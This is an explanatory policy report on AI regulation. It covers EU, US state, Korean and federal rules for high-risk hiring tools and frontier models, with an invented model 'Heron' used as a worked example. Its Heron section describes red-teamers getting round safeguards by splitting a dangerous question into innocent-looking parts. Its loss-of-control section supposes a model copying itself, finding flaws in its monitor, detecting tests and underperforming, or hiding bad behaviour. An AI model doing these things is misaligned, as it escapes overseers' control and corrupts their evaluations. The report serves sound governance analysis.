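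Self-certification is quick and cheap, and the developer knows the product best. There may also not be enough notified bodies to examine every hiring and exam-marking program in Europe. A false declaration is risky for the developer, because a regulator can demand the file at any time and have the product withdrawn. But regulators usually open a file because something has visibly gone wrong, and biased hiring software rarely causes visible accidents. A developer that tested for the wrong thing is also unlikely to discover the mistake by reviewing its own paperwork.

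In case internal control isn't enough, Article 43 of the Act lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law. The Commission must first consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To judge how well internal control has worked, it will need regulators to inspect a sample of files even when nobody has complained, because a lack of known problems could simply mean that nobody has looked.

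### What must the employer do?

The supermarket also has duties under Article 26. It must follow the developer's instructions and have people with the training and authority to overrule the tool supervise it. If it controls the information going into the tool, it must make sure the information is relevant and representative. A tool tested on applications for office jobs may work badly for bakers and delivery drivers.

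The supermarket must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to help decide about them. Before using such a system in the workplace, for example to choose staff for promotion, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. If the supermarket has reason to think the tool is endangering people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the tool and alert the developer and the regulator. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the tool's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

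Human supervision could easily become a formality here. The recruiter sees only the top fifth of applicants, so she can reject a bad candidate whom the tool ranked highly but can't rescue a good one ranked too low. She would never see the 40 qualified women missed in the second test. To catch such errors, the supermarket would have to ask her to read a random sample of the rejected CVs as well. The Act doesn't explicitly require this, though a careful developer could put it in the instructions, which the supermarket would then have to follow.

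Most private employers don't have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. Article 27 imposes that duty mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that bought the same CV tool would have to do the assessment and send the results to the regulator.

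### What happens when the system changes?

Unlike a toy, an AI system can change considerably after it is sold, because developers often update software and some systems continue to learn from new data. A test done before sale can therefore soon be out of date.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the developer didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning after sale don't count if the developer described them in advance in the documentation. The developer of the CV tool could state, for example, that it will retrain the model every three months on new applications, repeat both tests, and keep the old version if the new one fails. It could then update the tool for years without a new assessment. It would need one if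 it wanted the tool to score video interviews as well.

This is a sensible arrangement, but for a self-certified product nobody outside the company has agreed to the plan. The developer decides which changes to describe in advance, has an incentive to describe them broadly, and later decides whether an update goes beyond them.

If the CV tool runs on a large company's general-purpose model, an update to that model may also shift the tool's scores, even though the tool's developer has changed nothing. The developer can't know whether the tool still complies until it repeats its tests. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the two companies about the information and technical access the developer needs, so the developer should insist on advance notice of updates.

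The US Food and Drug Administration handles the same problem in AI medical devices by approving a plan for changes together with the device. Congress gave it explicit authority to do this in December 2022. The agency's guidance calls for a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the updated version finds at least as many tumours as before and raises no more false alarms. The company could then release the update without a new application. A change outside the plan falls under the FDA's normal rules, which may require a new application.

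The paperwork resembles the EU's, but an outside expert reads the FDA's version and can reject a vague plan. In Europe, a notified body does a similar review of medical device documentation, but the CV tool gets no such review. An inexpensive improvement would be to require developers of self-certified systems to publish their planned changes and the test results for each update, so that customers could at least compare the two.

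### Why did the EU postpone these duties?

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which proposed a delay. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and it became law on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the CV tool, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, a delay of 12 months.

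The standards, the Commission's guidance and the national authorities were all late, so the European Union concluded that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. The missing standards matter because a developer that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. Without a standard, every company has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and the regulator may disagree.

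Civil society groups strongly opposed the change. In November 2025 more than 120 organisations, including digital rights groups and trade unions, condemned the wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of fundamental rights. Campaigners argued that the delay would leave people unprotected while companies kept using AI to make decisions about their jobs and benefits. They also objected to the Commission's plan to exempt developers from registering in the public database if they had decided that their Annex III system wasn't high-risk. The final law keeps the registration duty but requires less information.

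Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticized the reform from the other side. Raposo believes that the Act overregulates high-risk AI systems, and called the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed the demands without reducing them. Both criticisms have some force. The delay was hard to avoid by the summer of 2026, when the supervisors weren't ready, but it doesn't settle what counts as an acceptable risk. The Commission could also have written its own technical specifications, which Article 41 allows when the standards bodies miss their deadlines.

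The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a developer has lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems for private employers have no final date. A developer that launches its CV tool in November 2027 could avoid the requirements for years. It would also have a reason not to fix the tool, because redesigning it to treat women more fairly might count as a significant change and end the exemption. Many products will probably lose the exemption anyway because developers update them often.

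### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, well before the EU's duties for high-risk systems. It covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy, lending and hiring. A company must work out in advance whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. If the system is high-impact, the company must manage the risks, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, provide human supervision and keep records.

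So a Korean developer of the CV tool would do much of the same work as a European one, but it wouldn't need a conformity assessment before sale. The law only calls for companies to try to get outside certification. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the law is better suited to establishing good habits than to stopping a company determined to ignore it.

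Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI. Most employers using a tool like this one would also have had to assess its impact every year. Businesses complained about the cost, and the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that criticised Colorado's in particular.

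In May 2026, before the duties took effect, Colorado replaced them with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. It focuses on telling people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explaining unfavourable decisions, and letting them correct wrong information and ask for human review. A rejected applicant in Denver will be more likely to learn that software was involved. But the law drops the general duty of care and the yearly impact assessments, so it depends on her noticing the problem and complaining.

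## What must a developer show before releasing a frontier model?

Unlike a CV tool, a frontier model has no single purpose that its developer can test it for. The developer instead has to work out how the model might contribute to a disaster, decide how much risk is tolerable and explain that decision. The EU and California already require some version of this. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois start a year later.

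### Which developers do the laws cover?

A good coverage test would include only the few companies able to build a dangerous model, and companies could clearly tell before training begins whether they were covered. Training compute works well for telling them in advance, because companies plan and pay for their computing before they use it.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies regardless of the company's revenue. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capability or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, according to its *Article 51* page.

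The three US state laws set the compute threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and divide developers by revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires every company above the compute threshold to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Only a "large frontier developer" must also publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

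The revenue test spares small companies some paperwork, but revenue is a poor sign of danger. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations before it has sold anything. If it released the model in Europe, the EU's rules would apply in full, but in California it could release a model with advanced capabilities in biology without publishing any assessment of the risk. Anthropic (2026), in a proposal written mainly for the US federal government, would close this gap by also counting research spending. The proposal would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

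New York's original RAISE Act applied to companies that had spent a total of over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered some models of similar capability whose computing had cost more than $5 million. An amendment replaced the $100 million test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended text has no $5 million clause, which matters because a developer can sometimes train a small model cheaply to imitate a large one.

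Better training methods also make compute thresholds outdated. If a developer can match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations using only 2 × 10²⁵, the new model is just as dangerous and still exceeds the EU's threshold, but it falls outside all three state laws.

The state laws count later training toward the threshold as well, which blocks one easy way around it. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the laws apply. They don't count the computing a model uses to answer questions, although extra computing at that stage can make an existing model more capable.

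A direct test of capability would be better in principle. A recital to the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls for capability benchmarks alongside the compute threshold, and Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later. But a company can't test a model's capability before it has a model. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions by January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check. The EU probably has the most workable arrangement, which uses compute as a first filter and includes a power to designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

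### What do the laws require?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack (Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

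The article doesn't explain how to assess the risk of, say, a biological attack. For that, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote a detailed chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until an official European standard exists. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account to date of what the EU expects. A developer that follows it takes these steps before release:

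1. It identifies the risks. The list always includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, plus any other systemic risks the developer finds.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how the harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. It compares the results with acceptance criteria in its safety framework. For the four listed risks, these must include measurable levels of capability, called tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached.
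4. If the risk is unacceptable, it holds the model back or restricts it, adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.
5. It sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the release.

A developer can skip some of the work if its new model scores no higher than one that has already been through the process and the developer sees no new danger.

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) notes. The law relies on publication. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are adequate before release, and protects unreleased models from theft. It must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days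 of any material change. When it releases a model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card.

The other two states copied most of this. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles the same ten topics, and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit. Both states also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement covers names, owners and contact details, not safety.

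| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main documents | Framework and Model Report for the AI Office (under the Code) | Public framework and risk summaries | Same, with a detailed framework, plus a disclosure statement | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement and audit report |
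| Start | August 2025; August 2027 for older models | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
| Must the risk be acceptable? | Yes, by criteria the developer sets and justifies | No, but the developer must follow its framework | No, but the developer must follow its framework | No, but the developer must follow its framework |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard because developers offer their models across the country. A company that also sells in Europe must meet the stricter European rules there, regardless of what it discloses to the public in California.

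### An example with dangerous biological knowledge

A developer has trained a model called Heron with extensive knowledge of biology. The company, the model and all the figures are invented.

Under the developer's framework, Heron counts as dangerous if it gives people with little training serious help towards a biological weapon. To test this, the developer recruits 200 volunteers with basic biology training and sets them a written planning exercise about a harmless organism. Half may use only the internet. The others may also use a version of Heron without safeguards, so that the test measures the model's full capabilities. Experts mark the answers. Of the 100 volunteers with only the internet, 12 pass, compared with 31 of the 100 with Heron, a difference of 19 percentage points.

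The framework sets the danger level at 20 points and subtracts a safety margin of 5, so the working threshold is 15, which Heron has crossed. Without the margin, Heron would have passed. The Code requires a margin because testers may not discover everything a model can do, and because people may later find ways around its safeguards. The measured difference is also subject to chance, and with only 100 volunteers in each group, the true difference could plausibly be as large as 30 points.

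Under the Code, the developer can't release Heron in this state, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a second program that reads conversations and blocks harmful answers. It also reserves some advanced biology features for researchers whose identity it has checked. Then it repeats the experiment with new volunteers and the protected model. With Heron, 14 of 100 pass, compared with 12 of 100 without it. The difference is well within the limit.

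Ordinary volunteers aren't determined attackers, so the developer also pays specialists to try to get round the safeguards. They make 1,000 disguised requests, and 40 of them produce a dangerous answer, but the framework allows only 10 (1%). Most of the successful requests split a dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones, so the developer changes the blocking program to check the whole conversation. In a fresh set of 1,000 attempts, 6 succeed.

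The result meets the limit, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 0.6% chance of success, someone who makes 200 attempts has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.994²⁰⁰) of getting at least one dangerous answer. The developer therefore closes any account after five blocked requests. That cuts the attacker's chance to about 3%, as long as they can't open another account.

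The developer must then explain in detail, in the Model Report, why the remaining risk is acceptable, how it reached its decision, and which foreseeable events would undermine the explanation. For Heron, one such event would be if someone published a trick that beats the safeguards more than 1% of the time. The developer would then have to update the report. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials don't see only examples the company picked. The public would get much less. In California, the developer would publish summaries of the tests and results, and could remove details that might help an attacker.

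Heron has met both limits, so the developer releases it without needing any authority's approval. The AI Office only needs to receive the report by the release date, and a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

The Code would have required the developer to hold Heron back after the first attack test, when 4% of requests got through, because that result failed the developer's own criteria. In California, whether the developer could legally have released Heron at that point depends on how it worded its framework. The release would break the law if the framework promised not to release a model above the 1% limit, but it might well be legal if the framework promised only to consider all test results carefully.

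### Is it enough to publish a framework and follow it?

Under SB 53, a company takes much less legal risk by writing in generalities than by making precise promises, because the state has a clear way to show that a precise promise was broken. The law therefore gives developers some reason to be vague, and at least one may already have taken advantage of this.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its safety practices briefly and in general terms. Bullock thinks California has no realistic way to make xAI provide the detail its competitors usually do. The law's wording supports this reading, because it lists the topics a framework must describe but sets no minimum depth. This is awkward for the legislature, which passed SB 53 partly because some developers' voluntary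 reports weren't good enough.

A short framework doesn't prove that a company does little safety work, and xAI might do more than it publishes. There is a good case for letting developers write their own frameworks, and Bullock, despite the criticism of xAI, calls California's light touch a good thing. No official could have told Heron's developer that 15 points was the right threshold. The best tests change as models improve, so a test written into law today could soon be useless.

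But the main argument for SB 53 is that it produces evidence for better laws later, and a vague framework produces very little. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks must be. Legislators could settle the dispute more easily by treating the quality of a framework separately from the level of risk it allows. A law can require a developer to state a measurable threshold and what it will do if a model crosses it, without setting the threshold itself.

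New York's office could use its rulemaking power to define "in detail", although Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal government could. The draft Great American AI Act, a federal bill, would let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks. Bullock likes that power but opposes the draft as written because it would override too many state laws. Anthropic wants developers to publish risk reports every six months and proposes a useful test for them. Someone who reads only the public information should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything. A report on Heron that left out the 31 passes and the 40 successful attacks would fail that test.

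The EU's Code is the most demanding of these texts now in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the frameworks of five companies, including one xAI published in August 2025, with the Code's requirement for clear and measurable thresholds. But the Code lets the developer choose the threshold. Heron's developer could have chosen 40 points instead of 20 and passed at the first attempt, as long as it could justify that number to the AI Office. Officials would at least have a specific justification to challenge.

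For now, the best rule would probably specify what a framework must contain and let the developer set the numbers. Following it needn't cost much, because METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published a free template based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. A developer could fill in the blanks carelessly, but outsiders would find a bad number easier to criticise than a missing one.

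### What would a safety case add?

Heron's test results don't by themselves show that the release is safe. A safety case would connect them in an argument that a critic could take apart. Heron's might rest on four claims:

- Ordinary users get little dangerous help from the protected model.
- Skilled attackers rarely get round the safeguards.
- Nobody can steal the model and remove the safeguards.
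- The developer will notice if a safeguard fails, and will fix it quickly.

The volunteer experiment supports the first claim, and the attack test supports the second. Neither is evidence about theft. A thief who removed the safeguards would have the version that helped 31 of 100 volunteers pass, so the whole argument depends on the company's security.

Under the Code, a developer must decide which attackers its security should withstand. These must include insiders and outside groups comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A foreign intelligence service could spend far more. If Heron's developer has prepared only for the smaller attackers, a safety case would expose the gap, which a list of test scores could miss. The developer would then have to improve its security or explain why it doesn't expect a government to steal the model.

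The Code comes close to requiring a safety case, since developers must justify the release in the Model Report and state when that justification would no longer hold. The three state laws require only summaries of the assessments and results. A full safety case would be worth requiring for models that cross a dangerous threshold, but it would be excessive for every minor update. Someone competent would also need to critique it, because the company writes it when it wants to release the model.

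### Could the law set a numerical limit on risk?

A risk limit goes further than a safety case by setting an unacceptable level of risk. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining this level makes the debate more precise, because people then have to decide how much risk they will accept.

If a law limited each developer to a 0.1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, regulators could compare companies on the same scale and add up their risks. Five developers at the limit would together create a risk of about 0.5% a year, if their risks were independent. When each company writes its own framework, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

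The difficulty is in finding out whether a model meets the limit. A rough estimate for Heron multiplies three numbers:

expected attacks per year = *N* × *p* × *q*

Here *N* is the number of people a year who seriously try to use Heron for a biological attack, *p* is the chance that each of them gets past the safeguards, and *q* is the chance that Heron's help then makes the difference between failure and success. If *N* is 10, *p* is 3% and *q* is 1%, the result is 0.003, or about a 0.3% chance of an attack each year, which is three times the limit. If only one person a year tries, the risk is 0.03%, well below the limit.

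The developer's tests give a reasonable estimate of *p*. Nobody has reliable figures for *N* or *q*, so two honest analysts could disagree by a factor of a hundred. A company could choose the assumptions that favor release and still appear rigorous.

The Code allows for this uncertainty. Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they may describe a risk as "moderate" instead of giving a figure. Two companies can use the same word for very different dangers. A regulator would learn more from a range with stated assumptions, even a wide one. Although a binding limit on total risk isn't practical yet, regulators could already limit something a laboratory can measure, such as the share of disguised requests that get through.

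### Why is loss of control harder to measure?

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers must set measurable tiers for this risk, as they must for biological weapons, but the tests available for it are much weaker.

For biology, Heron's developer could compare people who had the model with people who didn't. There is no similar comparison for loss of control, because the danger lies in what the model would do by itself, given a real opportunity. The developer can test whether the model is able to, for instance, copy itself to another computer or find a fault in the software that monitors it. Such tests can show that a model isn't yet capable of causing the harm, but they can't show that a capable model is safe, because they don't measure whether it would use its abilities.

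To find out how a capable model tends to behave, the developer has to observe it in a situation that tempts it to misbehave. The model may recognise the situation as a test, so a clean result could mean either that it is well behaved or that it detected the test. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming on it.

Testing can also miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent test runs, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. A popular model might carry out a million tasks a day, so a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. More failure-free runs would support a lower limit, but only if the tests resembled real use.

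Retesting is also less reliable here than it was for the biological safeguards. When the specialists found a trick that worked on Heron, the developer fixed the flaw and tested again with fresh requests. But if a developer trains a model on examples of its own bad behaviour, the model may stop behaving badly or only get better at hiding it. The Code mentions a form of this problem as a limitation developers should disclose, because such training can make later instances of the behaviour harder to identify.

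A numerical limit on loss of control would therefore seem more precise than it is. A developer can make a better argument by assuming the model might misbehave and restricting what it could do, for example by limiting which systems it can reach and keeping a reliable way to shut it down. Specialists can test those restrictions by acting as a misbehaving model and trying to get past them.

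## Who should check the evidence, and should release need permission?

Heron's developer designed the tests, chose the pass marks, ran the experiments and decided that the model had passed. A legislature can leave all of this to the developer, or it can bring in a private auditor, a government tester, or an authority whose permission the developer needs before release.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sees the model | What follows a bad result |
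|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (California, New York) | The developer | Its own staff and any outsiders it invites | The developer applies its own framework |
| Private audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The developer | An auditor, who may see mainly documents | The developer publishes a redacted report, and the state may sue over violations |
| Government testing without a veto (US, voluntary) | The government pays its testers | Officials | Officials share their findings, and the developer decides |
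| Prior approval (China, for public services) | The developer pays for its tests and the state for its review | Officials | The developer can't launch the service |

### Is self-assessment enough?

California and New York require large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but do not require them to involve any. Self-assessment is quick and limits the number of people who learn dangerous details.

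A developer can mislead people by publishing only the experiments that pass, even if every published number is accurate. Suppose Heron's true effect on the volunteers is exactly at the 15-point limit, so that each experiment has an even chance of passing. If the developer runs the experiment three times, it has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting at least one pass to publish. Leaving out the failures might break the states' bans on misleading statements, but nobody could enforce those bans without first learning that the failures existed.

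Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that the state laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Hadfield has an interest in the argument, having helped invent the main alternative now before Congress. Still, an outside reviewer who saw all three experiments would at least know how many had failed.

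### What does the Illinois audit add?

Illinois is the first state to require an independent safety audit of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer hires the auditor, who must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor must report on the developer's internal controls and any significant breaches.

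The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law, which includes following its own framework, but doesn't have to judge whether that framework is any good. A developer with a lax framework could therefore still get a clean report. Audits are also scheduled by date rather than by release, so a model released in February might not have its first audit until the following January.

The text that the Illinois Senate passed gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. It doesn't expressly mention staff or computer systems. The developer may ban note-taking and let the auditor read the materials only on its premises. These precautions make sense for secrets that would help a thief, but an auditor could complete the audit by reading about the model, without ever testing it.

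The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. In the Senate's version, the attorney general also gets the redacted copy. A bad report can lead to a lawsuit, but it doesn't stop the developer from selling the model.

### Why would an auditor go easy on a developer?

An auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to keep that developer happy. Illinois forbids auditors and developers to have a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible, until little except the fear of a lawsuit discourages developers from hiring one that will approve anything.

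The small number of customers makes this worse. An auditor of frontier models may have only five possible clients, so losing one would hurt it more than it would hurt an accountant with hundreds.

Suppose an auditor finds that Heron's developer skipped an attack test that its framework had promised. The audit contract is worth $4 million a year, and the auditor hopes to keep it for five more years. If it reports the omission, it expects a 50% chance of losing the contract, an average loss of $10 million. If it stays silent, it has a 5% chance of being found out and losing $40 million in legal costs and other business, an average loss of $2 million. The figures are invented, but they show how each remedy would work.

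| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays the auditor | $10 million | $2 million |
| The auditor could also lose a licence, raising the loss on discovery to $120 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| The regulator also rechecks more audits, raising the chance of discovery to 10% | $10 million | $12 million |
| No licence, but random assignment and a fixed fee from a common fund | $0 | $2 million |

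Licensing gives the auditor more to lose, but in this example it works only if the regulator also rechecks enough audits. Random assignment instead takes away the developer's power to punish an honest auditor. The regulator picks an auditor by lot from an approved list, and the auditor receives a fixed fee from a fund that all the developers pay into. The fund isn't enough without the lottery, because a developer that could still choose its auditor would choose the most lenient one.

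Good evidence for this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran an experiment with 473 factories. In one group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

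The experiment combined several remedies, so it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to audit than AI, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney, while two competent experts may honestly disagree about whether Heron's safeguards are good enough. Assigning auditors at random would remove their incentive to be lenient, but they would still need to know what to look for.

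It also requires a list of qualified auditors. Khan (2026) finds in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a detailed review of an OpenAI proposal, that no meaningful pool of such auditors exists yet. A regulator could start by assigning the few who exist for a fixed term and rotating them, which would still prevent a developer from dismissing an auditor for an unwelcome report.

### How would the federal bills license auditors?

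In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft Great American AI Act. It would create "independent verification organizations", private bodies that CAISI would license to check large frontier developers. They would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. They would report at least twice a year and whenever CAISI asked, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

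The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office adds that CAISI could revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees to verifiers and large developers.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The House referred it to two committees the same day, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records. The bill, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), divides the work according to the developer's size:

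- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a licensed verifier to assess it continuously.

The verifier would get access to the developer's staff, computer systems and documents, and would examine how the developer used its models internally. It would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to negotiate a milder version first. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond to the recommendations, and the verifier another seven to say whether the response was good enough. If new information overturned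 an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to report again within a week.

A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had ignored it. The provision is clever because a frank report protects the verifier's business. In the example above, it would add a penalty for staying silent but none for reporting honestly.

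The bill is weaker on the meaning of "acceptable". A developer's safeguards pass if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. Suppose Heron would bring $50 billion of benefits a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause would do $200 billion of damage. Heron would pass if the yearly chance of catastrophe were below 25%. Few people would call a 20% chance acceptable. A better test would be whether another safeguard would prevent more harm than it cost. The department could put this test into its rules for assessments, or Congress could write it into the bill.

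The June draft is also unclear about what would happen after a bad report. Hadfield writes that an attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous. On Bullock's more cautious reading, CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire a verifier or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the verifier's advice. A developer needs to know which reading is right before it decides whether to spend money acting on that advice.

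The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model. For less urgent failings, the developer would have to reply to each recommendation, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to carry them out. The Commerce Department's rules might, since the bill requires officials to specify when corrective action is mandatory.

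Victims of a catastrophe generally couldn't sue a licensed verifier over a model it had assessed, unless they could prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. No small testing firm could pay for a $200 billion disaster, so without immunity there might be no verifiers. But Bullock sees lawsuits as the last restraint on rubber-stamping, and immunity removes them, so licensing would have to keep verifiers rigorous instead. Developers would still hire their own verifiers under both bills. The FRONTIER Act would at least require a yearly report to Congress on how independent the verifiers are, but Congress could avoid much of the conflict of interest by requiring now that verifiers be assigned at random.

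### What can government testers do without a veto?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Heron's biological capabilities would not qualify it for review, however dangerous they were.

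The order sets no penalty for a bad result, and it can't be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Its advantage is that government testers can use secret intelligence that a private auditor may never see, and they don't depend on the developer's fees.

In August the administration presented the detailed framework to leading companies but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. A source in the article said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to exclude models with downloadable weights, and some of their developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models.

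The order lets a developer decline, so Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, overstated its terms when he called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". But the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's models only ten days after the order, so a developer might well doubt that declining was safe. Secrecy adds to that doubt. Officials have good reason to hide test questions that would help an attacker, but much less reason to hide which models the framework covers.

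The next agreement moved back towards private audits. On 29 September, Trump and the heads or founders of several AI companies signed an accord that the president called "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt internal controls, work with an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to consider the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

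If an auditor finds a serious fault, the report goes to the directors of the company that wants to release the model. A good board will act on it, and directors who have read a clear warning can't later claim they didn't know. But the accord is voluntary, and its signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

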